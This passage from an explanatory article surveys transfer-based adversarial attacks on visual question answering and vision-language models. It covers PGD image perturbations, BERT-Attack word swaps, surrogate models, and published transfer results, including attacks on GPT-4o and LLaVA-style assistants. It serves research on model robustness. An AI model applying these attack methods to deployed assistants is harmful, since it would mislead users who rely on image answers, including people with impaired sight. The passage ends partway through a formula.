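# Transfer-based adversarial attacks on visual question answering

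## What does it mean for an attack on visual question answering to transfer?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. For example, given a photograph of a pizza and the question "How many slices of pizza are there?", a system should return "8". People with impaired sight ask assistive devices questions like this, and general-purpose AI assistants now answer them for anyone who uploads a picture.

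An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong but a person would not. For the pizza, it could be a copy of the photograph in which each pixel is changed too little to notice, but for which the system answers "4". The most direct way to make such a copy requires the model's internals, which the owner of a commercial system rarely shares. So the attacker makes the example on a surrogate, a different model that anyone can download and inspect, and then submits the altered image or question to the target, the model they want to fool. If the target also fails, the attack has transferred. Transferability is the degree to which examples made on the surrogate also fool the target.

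### The task, its datasets and its scoring

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) defined the task in its present form in *VQA* and collected the first large dataset for it. They asked crowdworkers to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" but that any person could answer from the picture. The pizza question is one of these, and so is "Does this person have 20/20 vision?", which takes some common sense as well as seeing what is in the picture.

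Ten other people then answered each question, because people disagree for good reasons: one writes "white" where another writes "off-white". If $n$ of the ten gave the same answer as the system, the system scores

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right)$$

so three matching people are enough for full marks. The official code is slightly stricter. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it averages this score over every way of choosing nine of the ten people. Take an answer that two people gave. Leaving out one person removes one of those two in two cases out of ten, for a score of 1/3, and keeps both in the other eight, for 2/3. The average is 0.6. *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (2018) gives the whole scale: 30% for one match, 60% for two, 90% for three and 100% for four or more. Before comparing, the code puts everything in lower case, drops articles and turns number words into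 digits, so "Eight" counts as "8". "There are eight slices" does not.

Many of the original questions could be answered without the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "2" was the right answer to 39% of questions beginning "How many", and "tennis" to 41% of those beginning "What sport is". To counter this, they built the dataset now known as VQAv2. They showed workers a question, its image and the 24 most similar images, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, again with ten answers each. MCB, the model that had won the 2016 VQA challenge, scored 60.4% on the old validation questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones after the same training. The balancing also matters for attacks, because altering an image cannot change an answer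 that doesn't depend on it.

TextVQA, the other dataset that comes up often in this field, tests whether a system can read text in images. Singh, Natarajan and colleagues (2019), in *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, collected 45,336 questions on 28,408 images of things like billboards and traffic signs. One asks "which brand are the crayons?", and the answer, "crayola", appears in the picture as rotated text. Another asks for a licence number, which most systems in 2019 could not give because they picked from a fixed list of common answers.

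### Which models can answer a question

Most models in this literature are vision-language pre-trained models, which developers train on millions of image-text pairs and then adapt to particular tasks. Their basic component is the encoder, which turns an image or a text into an embedding, a vector or set of vectors.

CLIP is the best-known dual encoder. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and the only contact between the two is a dot product at the end, which measures how similar the two embeddings are. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision (2021)* introduced it, with training on 400 million image-text pairs. The training is contrastive: it rewards the model for matching each image to its own caption and not to the other captions. In a common form of the objective, the probability that image $I$ belongs with text $T_m$ out of $M$ candidates is

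$$p(T_m \mid I) = \frac{\exp(s(I, T_m)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(s(I, T_k)/\tau)}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of the two embeddings and $\tau$ is a scaling factor. Training raises this probability for the true pair. What comes out of it is cross-modal alignment, meaning that an image and a text with the same meaning get nearby embeddings.

CLIP's dot product between image and text embeddings is enough for image-text retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption, but it does not produce answers. In *ViLT*, Kim, Son and Kim (2021) trained a small classifier on top of CLIP's combined embeddings to judge whether a sentence was true of a pair of images. Its accuracy was 50.99%, where guessing gives 50%. They trained only the classifier and tested it on that reasoning task, not on VQA, but the result fits their view that a dot product is too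 shallow a way to combine image and text for such tasks.

Fused models add layers in which image and text interact. ALBEF, introduced in *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021), has an image encoder, a text encoder and a multimodal encoder that combines their outputs. Pre-training applies the contrastive objective to the first two and trains the multimodal encoder to fill in masked words and to tell matching image-text pairs from mismatched ones. The pre-trained model cannot answer questions, so Li and colleagues added a text-generating decoder, fine-tuned the whole model on VQA data and restricted it to 3,192 possible answers. TCL, from *Vision-Language Pre-Training with Triple Contrastive Learning* (2022), has the same three-encoder layout.

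ViLT has no separate deep encoders. It cuts the image into patches, converts each to a vector with one linear step, and feeds patches and words together into a single transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It too needs fine-tuning before it can do VQA, which it treats as a choice among 3,129 answers. On the same VQAv2 test split, ViLT scored 71.26 and ALBEF 75.84, both in 2021. *VLMo* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents one network that developers can fine-tune as a fused model for VQA or use as a dual encoder for retrieval.

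Multimodal assistants connect a vision encoder to a large language model. Usually, a small adapter converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model processes alongside the words of the question, and further training on instructions and conversations about images makes the combined model usable. An assistant can answer free-form questions without fine-tuning on a VQA dataset or a fixed answer list. Several are openly available to download, including Gemma, Phi and Llama, which Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) name in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*. They observe that this openness also makes attacks easier.

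### Changing the image: projected gradient descent

Most attacks on images build on projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For the pizza, the loss could be the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate assigns to "8". The gradient of the loss then shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make the answer worse. PGD moves every value one small step in the harmful direction, cuts back any value that has strayed too far from the original, and repeats:

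$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} \mathcal{L}(f(x_t, q),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $q$ the question, $y$ the correct answer, $f$ the surrogate, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ clips every value in the image to within $\epsilon$ of its original value, and this limit is called the perturbation budget. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls this same update I-FGSM. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget.

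An attack with a budget of 2/255 and a step size of 1/255 can change a pixel value of 120, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, to anything from 118 to 122.

1. The gradient is positive, so the value rises to 121.
2. The gradient is still positive, and the value rises to 122.
3. The gradient is positive again. The step gives 123, and the clipping returns it to 122.
4. The gradient has turned negative, because the other pixels have changed in the meantime. The value falls to 121.

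A pixel that started at 254 would face a second limit, since no value can exceed 255.

Using only the sign of the gradient suits a budget that limits the change to each pixel value. For small changes $\delta$, the loss grows by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel value $i$. If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$ in either direction, the sum is largest when every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient, however small that gradient is. A colour image of 384 by 384 pixels, the size ALBEF uses after fine-tuning, has 442,368 such values. Shifting one of them by two levels has almost no effect, but the attack shifts all of them in directions that increase the loss.

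An attack needs a different loss when the surrogate doesn't produce answers. In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) used the distance between the embeddings of the altered and original images, and ran PGD for ten steps at a budget of 2/255 to increase it. PGD has to start from a random perturbation here because the distance is at its minimum of zero at the original image, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction to follow.

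### Changing the question: BERT-Attack

Text does not allow small steps. There is no word 2/255 of the way from "slices" to something else, so an attack on the question has to swap whole words. The standard tool is BERT-Attack, named after the language model BERT. On the pizza question it would go like this:

1. Hide each word in turn and record how much the surrogate's output changes. Suppose hiding "slices" changes it most.
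2. Give BERT the whole question, with "slices" back in place, and have it propose other words for that position: "pieces", "kinds", "boxes" and so on. Because BERT sees the original word, its proposals tend to stay closer to that word's meaning.
3. Try each proposal in the question, and keep the one that does the most damage to the surrogate's output.

Zhang and colleagues let the attack replace one word, with ten proposed substitutes to choose from, and measured damage by how far the text's embedding moved. With those settings, attacking the seven-word pizza question takes seven trials to rank the words and ten to test the substitutes. The attack only has to run the surrogate many times and doesn't need a gradient.

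In VQA, this method can change a question's correct answer, which pixel changes mostly don't do. BERT proposes words that fit the sentence but may not preserve its meaning. For example, "How many pieces of pizza are there?" and "How many boxes of pizza are there?" are both natural sentences, but only the first keeps the original question's meaning. The second has a different correct answer. A model that gives that answer is right, but a script that compares it with the old answer will record a successful attack. Success rates for attacks on questions are therefore less reliable than those for attacks on images, unless someone has checked that people would still give the original answer.

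### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole target and can run PGD on it directly, so the attack doesn't need to transfer. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about the target's internals. In the grey-box setting, the attacker knows part of the target. For example, they might know that a company built its assistant on a public CLIP vision encoder, but not which language model it uses.

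Wang and colleagues divide black-box attacks by how much access to the target they need. Some use the target's output probabilities, some use only its final answers, and transfer-based attacks need no contact with the target until the adversarial example is finished. This makes transfer-based attacks hard to notice, because they don't require a long run of suspicious queries. The line between grey-box and black-box attacks is not always clear. If the surrogate happens to contain the target's own encoder, the experiment is close to a grey-box test, even if the paper calls it black-box.

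An untargeted attack succeeds if it makes the answer wrong, while a targeted attack must produce a particular answer the attacker chose beforehand, such as "4" for the pizza. This "target answer" is unrelated to the "target model". Targeted attacks are generally harder, though there is little difference for yes-or-no questions, which have only one sensible wrong answer.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of the model's correct answers that become wrong after the attack. If a model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly and the attack makes it get 300 of those wrong, the rate is 300/750, or 40%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions would give 30%, so rates from two papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator. VQA answers can also receive partial scores, such as 60%, so experimenters have to choose the score at which an answer counts as correct.

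A high success rate on the surrogate is weak evidence of a high rate on the target. Wang and colleagues measured the gap for image classification, where a model only has to name what is in the picture. They ran the signed-step attack on the classifier ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, eight times that of the worked example. The resulting images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, but they fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer only 7.5%.

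### An early demonstration on VQA models

The first transfer result for VQA was surprisingly strong. Xu, Chen and colleagues reported it in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, a 2017 preprint that appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2018. They worked with MCB and with N2NMN, a model that assembles a different network for each question from smaller modules. Part of their aim was to find out whether that flexible structure would resist attack better than MCB's fixed one.

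They altered only the image and left the question alone. Their attack was targeted, and it minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(x', a^{*}) + \lambda_1 \mathbf{1}[a \neq a^{*}]\,\big(\tau - \mathcal{L}(x', a)\big) + \lambda_2 \max\big(0,\; d(x', x) - B + m\big)$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $a^{*}$ the answer the attacker wants and $a$ the answer the model currently gives. $\mathcal{L}(x', a^{*})$ is small when the model finds $a^{*}$ likely. The middle term pushes down the current answer for as long as it differs from $a^{*}$, with $\tau$ a constant that keeps the term from going negative. The last term does nothing until the image comes within a margin $m$ of the distance limit $B$. Distance here is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, with a limit of 20 on the 0–255 scale and an average below 10 in practice. Under a budget of 2/255 that figure could never exceed 2, so these were much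 larger changes than the ones later studies allow, although Xu and colleagues found the altered images hard to tell from the originals by eye.

The main test used 100 hand-picked combinations of image, question and wrong answer. Both models answered all 100 questions correctly on the original images, and each wrong answer was plausible for its question. With full access to the models, the attack succeeded on all 100 for both. In one case, both models had based their original answer on a stop sign. The altered images shifted their attention to a nearby street sign, and they answered that it was a one-way sign.

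Xu and colleagues then tested each model on the images made on the other. Of the 100 made on MCB, 79 transferred to N2NMN, and 60 transferred in the other direction. Earlier work on image classifiers, which they cite, had found that almost no targeted examples transfer from one model to another. They describe the test in one paragraph of the preprint's appendix and left it to the supplementary material in the conference version.

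The 79% rate may not hold generally. It comes from 100 cases, so chance alone could shift it by eight to ten percentage points either way. The attack also targeted plausible wrong answers, which are easier to force. When Xu and colleagues tried to force answers that made no sense for the question, such as a colour in reply to "how many", the attack mostly failed even with full access, succeeding 7.8% of the time on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. Both models had learned which answers go with which questions, so a plausible wrong answer had fewer competitors.

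More importantly, MCB and N2NMN processed images with the same pre-trained network, ResNet-152, and Xu and colleagues attributed the transfer to this shared network. Their experiment was closer to grey-box than to black-box by the definitions above. The result is also old, and pre-trained transformers have since replaced the kind of model it tested. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2022 that findings from those older models do not readily carry over to pre-trained transformers.

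## Why does an input made to fool one model fool another?

An attack transfers when the changes that raise the surrogate's loss also raise the target's. If $g^{s}$ and $g^{\tau}$ are the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's losses at the same image, one signed step of size $\alpha$ computed on the surrogate changes the target's loss by roughly

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\tau} \approx \alpha \sum_i g^{\tau}_i \, \operatorname{sign}(g^{s}_i)$$

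Each pixel value where the two models' gradients have the same sign adds to the target's loss, and each one where the signs differ subtracts from it. If the target's gradient were equally large everywhere and the signs agreed at 55% of the pixel values, the step would raise the loss 10% as much (55 − 45) as a step computed on the target itself. If the two models had nothing in common, the signs would agree about half the time and the effects would cancel out.

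Models learn from similar images, often with similar objectives, and many contain the same pre-trained parts, so they can share weaknesses. But the attacker computes every step on the surrogate, so the perturbation also exploits weaknesses that only the surrogate has. The perturbation overfits to the surrogate, much as a model overfits to its training data.

### How much an attack loses on the way

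In *Set-level Guidance Attack*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) were the first to systematically measure this loss on vision-language pre-trained models. Their main task was image-text retrieval on Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with five captions each. They used ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP, one with a transformer image encoder and one with a convolutional one. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2/255 and replace one word. The rates below are for finding a caption for an image. An attack succeeds if a correct caption ranked first before the attack but not after it.

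Running PGD on the image and BERT-Attack on the text separately, with ALBEF as the surrogate, succeeded 65.69% of the time on ALBEF and 17.60% on TCL. Co-Attack, the method of Zhang and colleagues, coordinates the two perturbations. It succeeded more often on ALBEF (77.16%) but less often on TCL (15.21%). ALBEF and TCL have the same architecture and differ only in their pre-training objectives, so a shared architecture is not enough for an attack to transfer well.

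Lu and colleagues also ran the separate attacks on one input at a time:

| Surrogate | Target | Image only (%) | Text only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | ALBEF | 52.45 | 11.57 | 65.69 |
| ALBEF | TCL | 3.06 | 12.64 | 17.60 |
| ALBEF | CLIP (transformer) | 8.96 | 29.33 | 31.17 |
| TCL | ALBEF | 6.15 | 11.89 | 20.13 |
| CLIP (transformer) | CLIP (transformer) | 70.92 | 28.34 | 79.75 |
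| CLIP (transformer) | CLIP (convolutional) | 5.36 | 30.40 | 30.78 |
| CLIP (transformer) | TCL | 4.85 | 11.80 | 11.38 |

Almost all of the loss in transfer is on the image side. Word replacements chosen on TCL fooled ALBEF 11.89% of the time, and those chosen on ALBEF itself fooled it 11.57% of the time. The success of a text attack seems to depend on the target and hardly at all on the surrogate. The transformer version of CLIP failed on 27–30% of captions whichever of the four models was used to choose the word. A likely reason is that an attack with ten candidate words for one position has much less room to overfit than an attack on hundreds of thousands of pixel values. Some replacements also change the caption's meaning, which affects every model.

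Lu and colleagues concluded that perturbing both the image and the text consistently transfers better than perturbing one. Their results strongly support this for transfer between ALBEF and TCL, where the combined attack clearly beat either single attack. Elsewhere the advantage was small or absent. Across the twelve pairings of a surrogate with a different target, the combined attack beat text alone in eight, tied in one and was slightly worse in three. With CLIP as the surrogate, adding the altered image made little difference.

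Part of the drop comes from the retrieval task. Co-Attack pushes an image away from one caption, but the image has four others. On ALBEF, 80.6% of the altered images no longer matched any of their captions, but about half of those (50.5%) matched one of the other captions again on TCL. The effect transferred much better for the single caption that the attack had worked against, with 40.51% of the images that had stopped matching it on ALBEF also failing to match it on TCL. The perturbation had overfitted to a caption as well as to a model. Lu and colleagues designed SGA to push the image away from all its captions at once, and it reached 45.42% from ALBEF to TCL. In VQA, an image has no other captions to match, so this part of the drop may not apply.

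*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports SGA's results at a larger budget, 8/255, on the same dataset with slightly different step settings. Attacks made on ALBEF fooled TCL 87.42% of the time. They fooled the transformer version of CLIP only 37.05% of the time, compared with 33.38% at the smaller budget, and most of that success comes from replacing a word. A larger budget apparently helps a lot when the two models' gradients already agree and very little when they don't.

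### The vision encoder's family

In VQA, the best evidence on which shared parts matter comes from multimodal assistants. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built four assistants in the LLaVA framework, all starting from the same language model, Vicuna-7B, but with different vision encoders:

- CLIP, in its standard form.
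- FARE, which is CLIP after further training on adversarial images, with a constraint that keeps its embeddings close to CLIP's original ones.
- AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, two large encoders from a separate project. Their developers trained both on adversarial images from the start, first with web-scale image-text pairs and then with ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs.

They made untargeted adversarial images on each assistant in turn, for VQAv2 and for captioning, and showed them to all four. The attack used gradients through the whole assistant, including the language model. These are the VQAv2 accuracies at a budget of 8/255:

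| Images made on | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.66 | 66.72 | 66.36 | 68.02 |
| CLIP | 32.82 | 66.26 | 65.76 | 67.70 |
| FARE | 44.48 | 22.64 | 65.70 | 66.46 |
| AdvXL-H | 73.46 | 62.64 | 30.42 | 62.42 |
| AdvXL-G | 70.94 | 63.36 | 60.58 | 35.26 |

The assistants' shared language model contributed almost nothing to transfer. Images made on the CLIP assistant lowered its own accuracy by 43 points, but lowered that of every other assistant by less than one point. Malik and colleagues conclude that transfer depends largely on the vision encoder, and that it is strong within each family of encoders but weak between families.

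The second half of that conclusion oversimplifies the VQAv2 results. Images made on FARE lowered the CLIP assistant's score by 31 points, by far the largest transfer effect in the table, but images made on CLIP lowered the FARE assistant's score by only half a point. Transfer between the two AdvXL encoders lowered scores by just under six points each way, hardly more than the 4.7 points that the unrelated CLIP assistant lost on images made on AdvXL-G. Malik and colleagues tested on 500 images per dataset, so differences of a point or two could be chance. Transfer between CLIP and FARE was also lopsided in captioning. At 4/255, images made on FARE lowered the CLIP assistant's CIDEr score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 126 to 89. Images made on CLIP lowered the FARE assistant's score only from 118 to 117.

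One plausible explanation is that FARE's extra training removed many of CLIP's weaknesses and added few new ones. An attack on CLIP can then use weaknesses that FARE no longer has, but an attack on FARE has to use the remaining ones, most of which CLIP shares. Malik and colleagues did not test this.

Models in the same "family" here may share weights or only a training recipe. FARE started from CLIP's weights, and the two VQA models of Xu and colleagues, between which most examples transferred, also shared weights. The AdvXL encoders share a training recipe, as do ALBEF and TCL, more loosely. Image perturbations alone barely transferred between ALBEF and TCL at 2/255. Inherited weights therefore seem to predict transfer better than a shared training recipe does, though these experiments differ in task, budget and attack, and none was designed to compare the two.

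The LLaVA experiment shows that a common language model is not sufficient for transfer. It only suggests that a common encoder would be, because no two of the four assistants shared an encoder while using different language models. The image features that reach the language model provide some support for this suggestion. For the CLIP assistant, the features of adversarial images had a cosine similarity of only about 0.53 to those of the clean images, where 1 would mean the same direction. For an assistant that Malik and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, the figure was about 0.95. Much of the damage is therefore present before the language model processes the image.

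### Surrogate-specific bias, and subtracting it

Yu and colleagues looked for the part of an attack that depends on the surrogate rather than the picture. They used the transformer version of CLIP as the surrogate and made perturbations on the original photograph, on random noise, and on the average of all images in the dataset, which is a blur with no recognisable content. They then added each perturbation to the original photograph and tested the result on the other models.

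Perturbations made on noise or on the average image still fooled the surrogate. They lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL than perturbations made on the photograph did, but kept more of it on the convolutional version of CLIP. The surrogate's gradient also agreed better with those of ALBEF and TCL when the input was the photograph than when it was noise or the average image. Yu and colleagues call the model-dependent part of the attack direction surrogate-specific bias. They scaled the success rates relative to the surrogate's, so the comparison shows how much of each attack survived but little about its original strength.

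Their method, DeBias-Attack, estimates this bias during the attack and removes most of it. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between the image's and the text's embeddings, after a projection that keeps the directions in which captions vary most. Each of its eight steps goes as follows:

1. Update a main perturbation on the original image with an ordinary PGD step.
2. Take the dataset's average image, add fresh weak noise, and update a reference perturbation on it. An extra term in the loss keeps the reference perturbation from having the same effect as the main one.
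3. Put each perturbation on the original image and compute the loss gradient there. Call the results $g_m$ (main) and $g_r$ (reference).
4. Subtract from $g_m$ most of the part that points the same way as $g_r$:

$$d = g_m - \beta c\, g_r, \qquad c = \frac{\max(\langle g_m, g_r\rangle,\, 0)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}, \qquad \beta = 0.9$$

5. Update a third perturbation, the one the attacker will actually use, with the sign of its own gradient plus $d$.
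6. Choose the replacement word that most reduces the match with both the original and the newly altered image.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, with $g_m = (5, 1)$ and $g_r = (3, 3)$. Then $c = 18/18 = 1$ and $d = (5 - 2.7,\ 1 - 2.7) = (2.3, -1.7)$. If the third perturbation's own gradient is also $(5, 1)$, the sum is $(7.3, -0.7)$. The attack still raises the first value but lowers the second, which plain PGD would have raised. This happens because the main gradient's second component is positive but small, and smaller than the surrogate's general tendency would predict.

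Yu and colleagues tested this on retrieval, captioning and visual grounding (finding the part of an image that a phrase refers to), but not on VQA. The table gives their success rates for finding captions on Flickr30K at 8/255, beside those of SA-AET and GLEAM, two strong attacks published in 2025:

| Surrogate → target | SA-AET (%) | GLEAM (%) | DeBias-Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → CLIP (transformer) | 55.84 | 66.92 | 70.06 |
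| CLIP (transformer) → ALBEF | 36.40 | 51.83 | 61.52 |
| CLIP (convolutional) → TCL | 27.10 | 36.12 | 59.11 |
| ALBEF → TCL | 96.20 | 96.27 | 97.68 |
| TCL → ALBEF | 98.73 | 98.17 | 93.43 |

DeBias-Attack's gains are largest between unlike models. Both older attacks transfer better than it does from TCL to ALBEF. The result from ALBEF to TCL is unclear, because the paper's ablations, which vary one setting at a time, give 91.89% for what appears to be the same configuration. At that figure, DeBias-Attack would do worse in this direction too.

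In an ablation with ALBEF as the surrogate, removing only the subtraction ($\beta = 0$) lowers the success rate on the transformer version of CLIP from 70.06% at $\beta = 0.9$ to 56.93%. Some of that 13-point difference may come from tuning, since 0.9 was the best of the values tried on this same benchmark and the rate drops to 63.93% at $\beta = 1$. The choice of reference image matters less, as other mixtures of grey, average image and noise all gave between 66% and 69%.

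On TCL, the subtraction slightly reduced success, from 93.26% to 91.89%. A short derivation in the paper's appendix explains this. To first order, the subtraction changes the target's loss by an amount proportional to $-\langle g_\tau, g_r\rangle$, where $g_\tau$ is the target's gradient and $g_r$ is the surrogate's bias direction. The subtraction helps if the surrogate's bias works against the attack on the target, does nothing if the two are unrelated, and hurts if the target has the same bias. ALBEF and TCL probably do share such biases. An attacker who suspects that the target is closely related to the surrogate should then leave the bias in.

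The attack carried over to other tasks without being recomputed. In captioning, it lowered the CIDEr score from 133.3 to 56.3, where GLEAM had lowered it to 59.7. Yu and colleagues also asked several assistants, including GPT-4o, to describe images made on ALBEF. They counted an attack as successful when the CLIP similarity between image and description fell below the average for unaltered images. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 67.46% for DeBias-Attack and 58.70% for SA-AET. Some unaltered images also fall below that average, so the gap between the attacks is more informative than either rate.

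### Flat regions of the loss

Another common explanation is that transfer depends on the shape of the loss around the finished adversarial example. Suppose two adversarial images are within the budget. On the surrogate, one is on a narrow peak where the loss is 10 but falls to 2 a short distance away, and the other is on a broad plateau where the loss is 7. If the target's loss has the same shape but is slightly displaced, the loss may fall to 2 for the first image but stay at 7 for the second. The attacker should therefore prefer the second image, even though its loss on the surrogate is lower.

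Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) builds this idea into the attack:

$$\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \ \min_{\lVert n\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_n}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x' + n),\, y)$$

The inner part finds the small extra change $n$ that most helps the surrogate recover the right answer. The outer part then raises the loss at that point. An image on a narrow peak of the loss scores badly because a small $n$ is enough to lower the loss sharply.

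In the image-classification benchmark by Wang and colleagues, RAP transferred better than the plain signed-step attack, with an average success rate of 53.6% against 27.7%. Both attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, and the averages cover thirteen models and defences, including ResNet-50 itself. This result fits the flatness explanation, but other explanations also fit. EMI-FGSM, which averages gradients from several points along the previous step's direction, reached 54.7%, and Wang and colleagues describe its purpose as keeping the update direction stable, without mentioning flatness. It may find flat regions anyway, since it samples the surroundings of each point, but the benchmark doesn't measure the flatness of the regions where the attacks end up. RAP and EMI-FGSM also compute several gradients for each step, while the plain attack computes one, which could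 partly explain their higher success rates.

The explanation also assumes that the target's loss is a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, which is more plausible for similar models. RAP fooled VGG-16, a convolutional network like the surrogate, 87.8% of the time, but a vision transformer only 23.8%. For models as different as ALBEF and CLIP, a plateau in one model's loss may be weak evidence about the other's loss.

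## How can a model never trained to answer questions be used to attack one that is?

Running PGD on the pizza photograph means lowering the probability that a surrogate assigns to the answer "8". A vision-language model that has only been pre-trained doesn't assign one. ViLT, for example, learns in pre-training to fill in a hidden word in a caption and to judge whether a caption fits an image, but it gets its answer layer only in fine-tuning.

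An attacker can sometimes download a model already fine-tuned for VQA, since public versions exist for the standard datasets. But if a company has fine-tuned a public model on private data, such as medical images, the pre-trained version may be the most similar model the attacker can get. An attack built with it is grey-box if the attacker knows which public model the company used, and black-box if they have to guess.

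### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Such an attack works only if fine-tuning leaves some of the original model's weaknesses in place. The first evidence that it does came from image classification. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) reported that adversarial examples transfer better between convolutional networks linked by fine-tuning than between networks trained independently. It also warned that an attacker could release a pre-trained model and later attack models that others build on it. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) applied the idea to vision transformers, assuming the attacker has the pre-trained model and the test image but not the fine-tuned parameters.

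Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, ran a much larger test, also on image classification. They fine-tuned 352 classifiers from 21 public pre-trained models and compared about 20,000 pairs of surrogate and target, each pair descended from the same pre-trained model. Their simplest attack ignored the classes altogether. It ran PGD on the pre-trained model $B$ to maximise

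$$1 - \cos\big(B(x'),\, B(x)\big)$$

which is zero when the altered image $x'$ has an embedding in the same direction as the original's. This attack transferred better than almost all of the attacks made on fine-tuned surrogates, and came close to a white-box attack on the target.

Another test used a surrogate fine-tuned from the same ResNet-50 as the target, on the same data and with the same settings except for the batch size. On average, it worked no better than the pre-trained ResNet-50 alone. An attacker who has the right pre-trained weights therefore seems to gain little from adding the missing output layer, at least in classification.

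Arakelyan and colleagues also found that their attack beat a strong black-box method that queries the target, but they allowed that method only ten queries per image. They say such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. They also found that attacks from fine-tuned surrogates lost much of their strength when the target's developer had updated every weight and not just the last layers. This finding is more useful for VQA, because developers of VQA models usually update every weight.

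### Two losses that a pre-trained model can compute

*VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) used pre-trained vision-language models to attack their fine-tuned versions, but it queried the target after each attempt to see whether it had worked. The follow-up, *VQAttack* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, AAAI 2024), is specific to VQA and doesn't query the target until the end. It alters both the image and the question, and uses two other losses in place of the missing answer score.

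The first loss compares the surrogate's internal features for the original and altered inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \underbrace{\sum_{l}\sum_{j} \cos\big(f^{\,\text{img}}_{l,j},\, \hat{f}^{\,\text{img}}_{l,j}\big)}_{\text{image encoder}} + \underbrace{\sum_{l}\sum_{j} \cos\big(f^{\,\text{multi}}_{l,j},\, \hat{f}^{\,\text{multi}}_{l,j}\big)}_{\text{multimodal encoder}}$$

Here $f_{l,j}$ is the vector at layer $l$ for token $j$ (an image patch or a word) when the surrogate processes the original pair, and $\hat{f}_{l,j}$ is the corresponding vector for the altered pair. Every cosine starts at 1, and the attack lowers them. In ALBEF, the sum covers the twelve layers of the image encoder and the six of the multimodal encoder. Disturbing every layer is reasonable because fine-tuning may change some layers a lot and others hardly at all, and the attacker doesn't know which.

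But the feature loss takes no account of what the question asks. It could distort everything the surrogate represents about the tablecloth and leave the number of slices intact. The second loss aims at the answer itself, using the one skill from pre-training that resembles answering questions, which is filling in hidden words:

1. GPT-4 combines the question and the correct answer into a statement. For the pizza, this could be "There are 8 slices of pizza." The prompt requires the answer to appear in the statement and forbids any other output, because an opening like "Sure, here is the sentence" would interfere with the next steps.
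2. The attack hides the answer, leaving "There are ___ slices of pizza."
3. The surrogate receives this sentence with the altered image and assigns a probability to each word that could fill the gap.
4. The attack changes the image so that "8" becomes less likely.

Yin and colleagues call this masked answer anti-recovery. The loss, which the attack minimises, is

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in M_i} \log p\big(z_{i,j} \mid Z_i \text{ without its answer},\, \hat{I}\,\big)$$

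where $N$ is the number of correct answers, $Z_i$ the statement for the $i$-th answer, $M_i$ the hidden positions in it, $z_{i,j}$ the word that belongs in position $j$, and $\hat{I}$ the altered image. If the surrogate fills the gap with "8" at a probability of 0.6, the term for that word is −0.51. Lowering the probability to 0.05 brings it to −3.00. An answer like "stop sign" contributes one term for each word. When crowdworkers gave several correct answers, each one gets its own statement, so the attack doesn't just move the surrogate from "8" to "eight".

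This loss is only a stand-in for the score the target computes. In ViLT, the gap-filling layer uses the vector at the hidden word, while the VQA layer that replaces it uses a separate summary vector. Both vectors come from the same transformer, so an attack that damages one will often damage the other, but this is not guaranteed.

In each iteration, the attack takes one signed step on the feature loss and one on the masked-answer loss, and clips the image to the budget after each. (The published algorithm adds the sign of the gradient to the image. Since the aim is to lower both losses, it should subtract it.)

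### Changing the question every few steps

Yin and colleagues don't alter the question at every iteration. Swapping a word changes the surrogate's features abruptly, which can throw off the gradients for the image. There are also few words to swap, since the average VQAv2 question has 6.21. Their attack therefore updates the question only at iterations $m$ for which

$$m \bmod \left\lfloor \frac{M}{|W| + 1} \right\rfloor = 0$$

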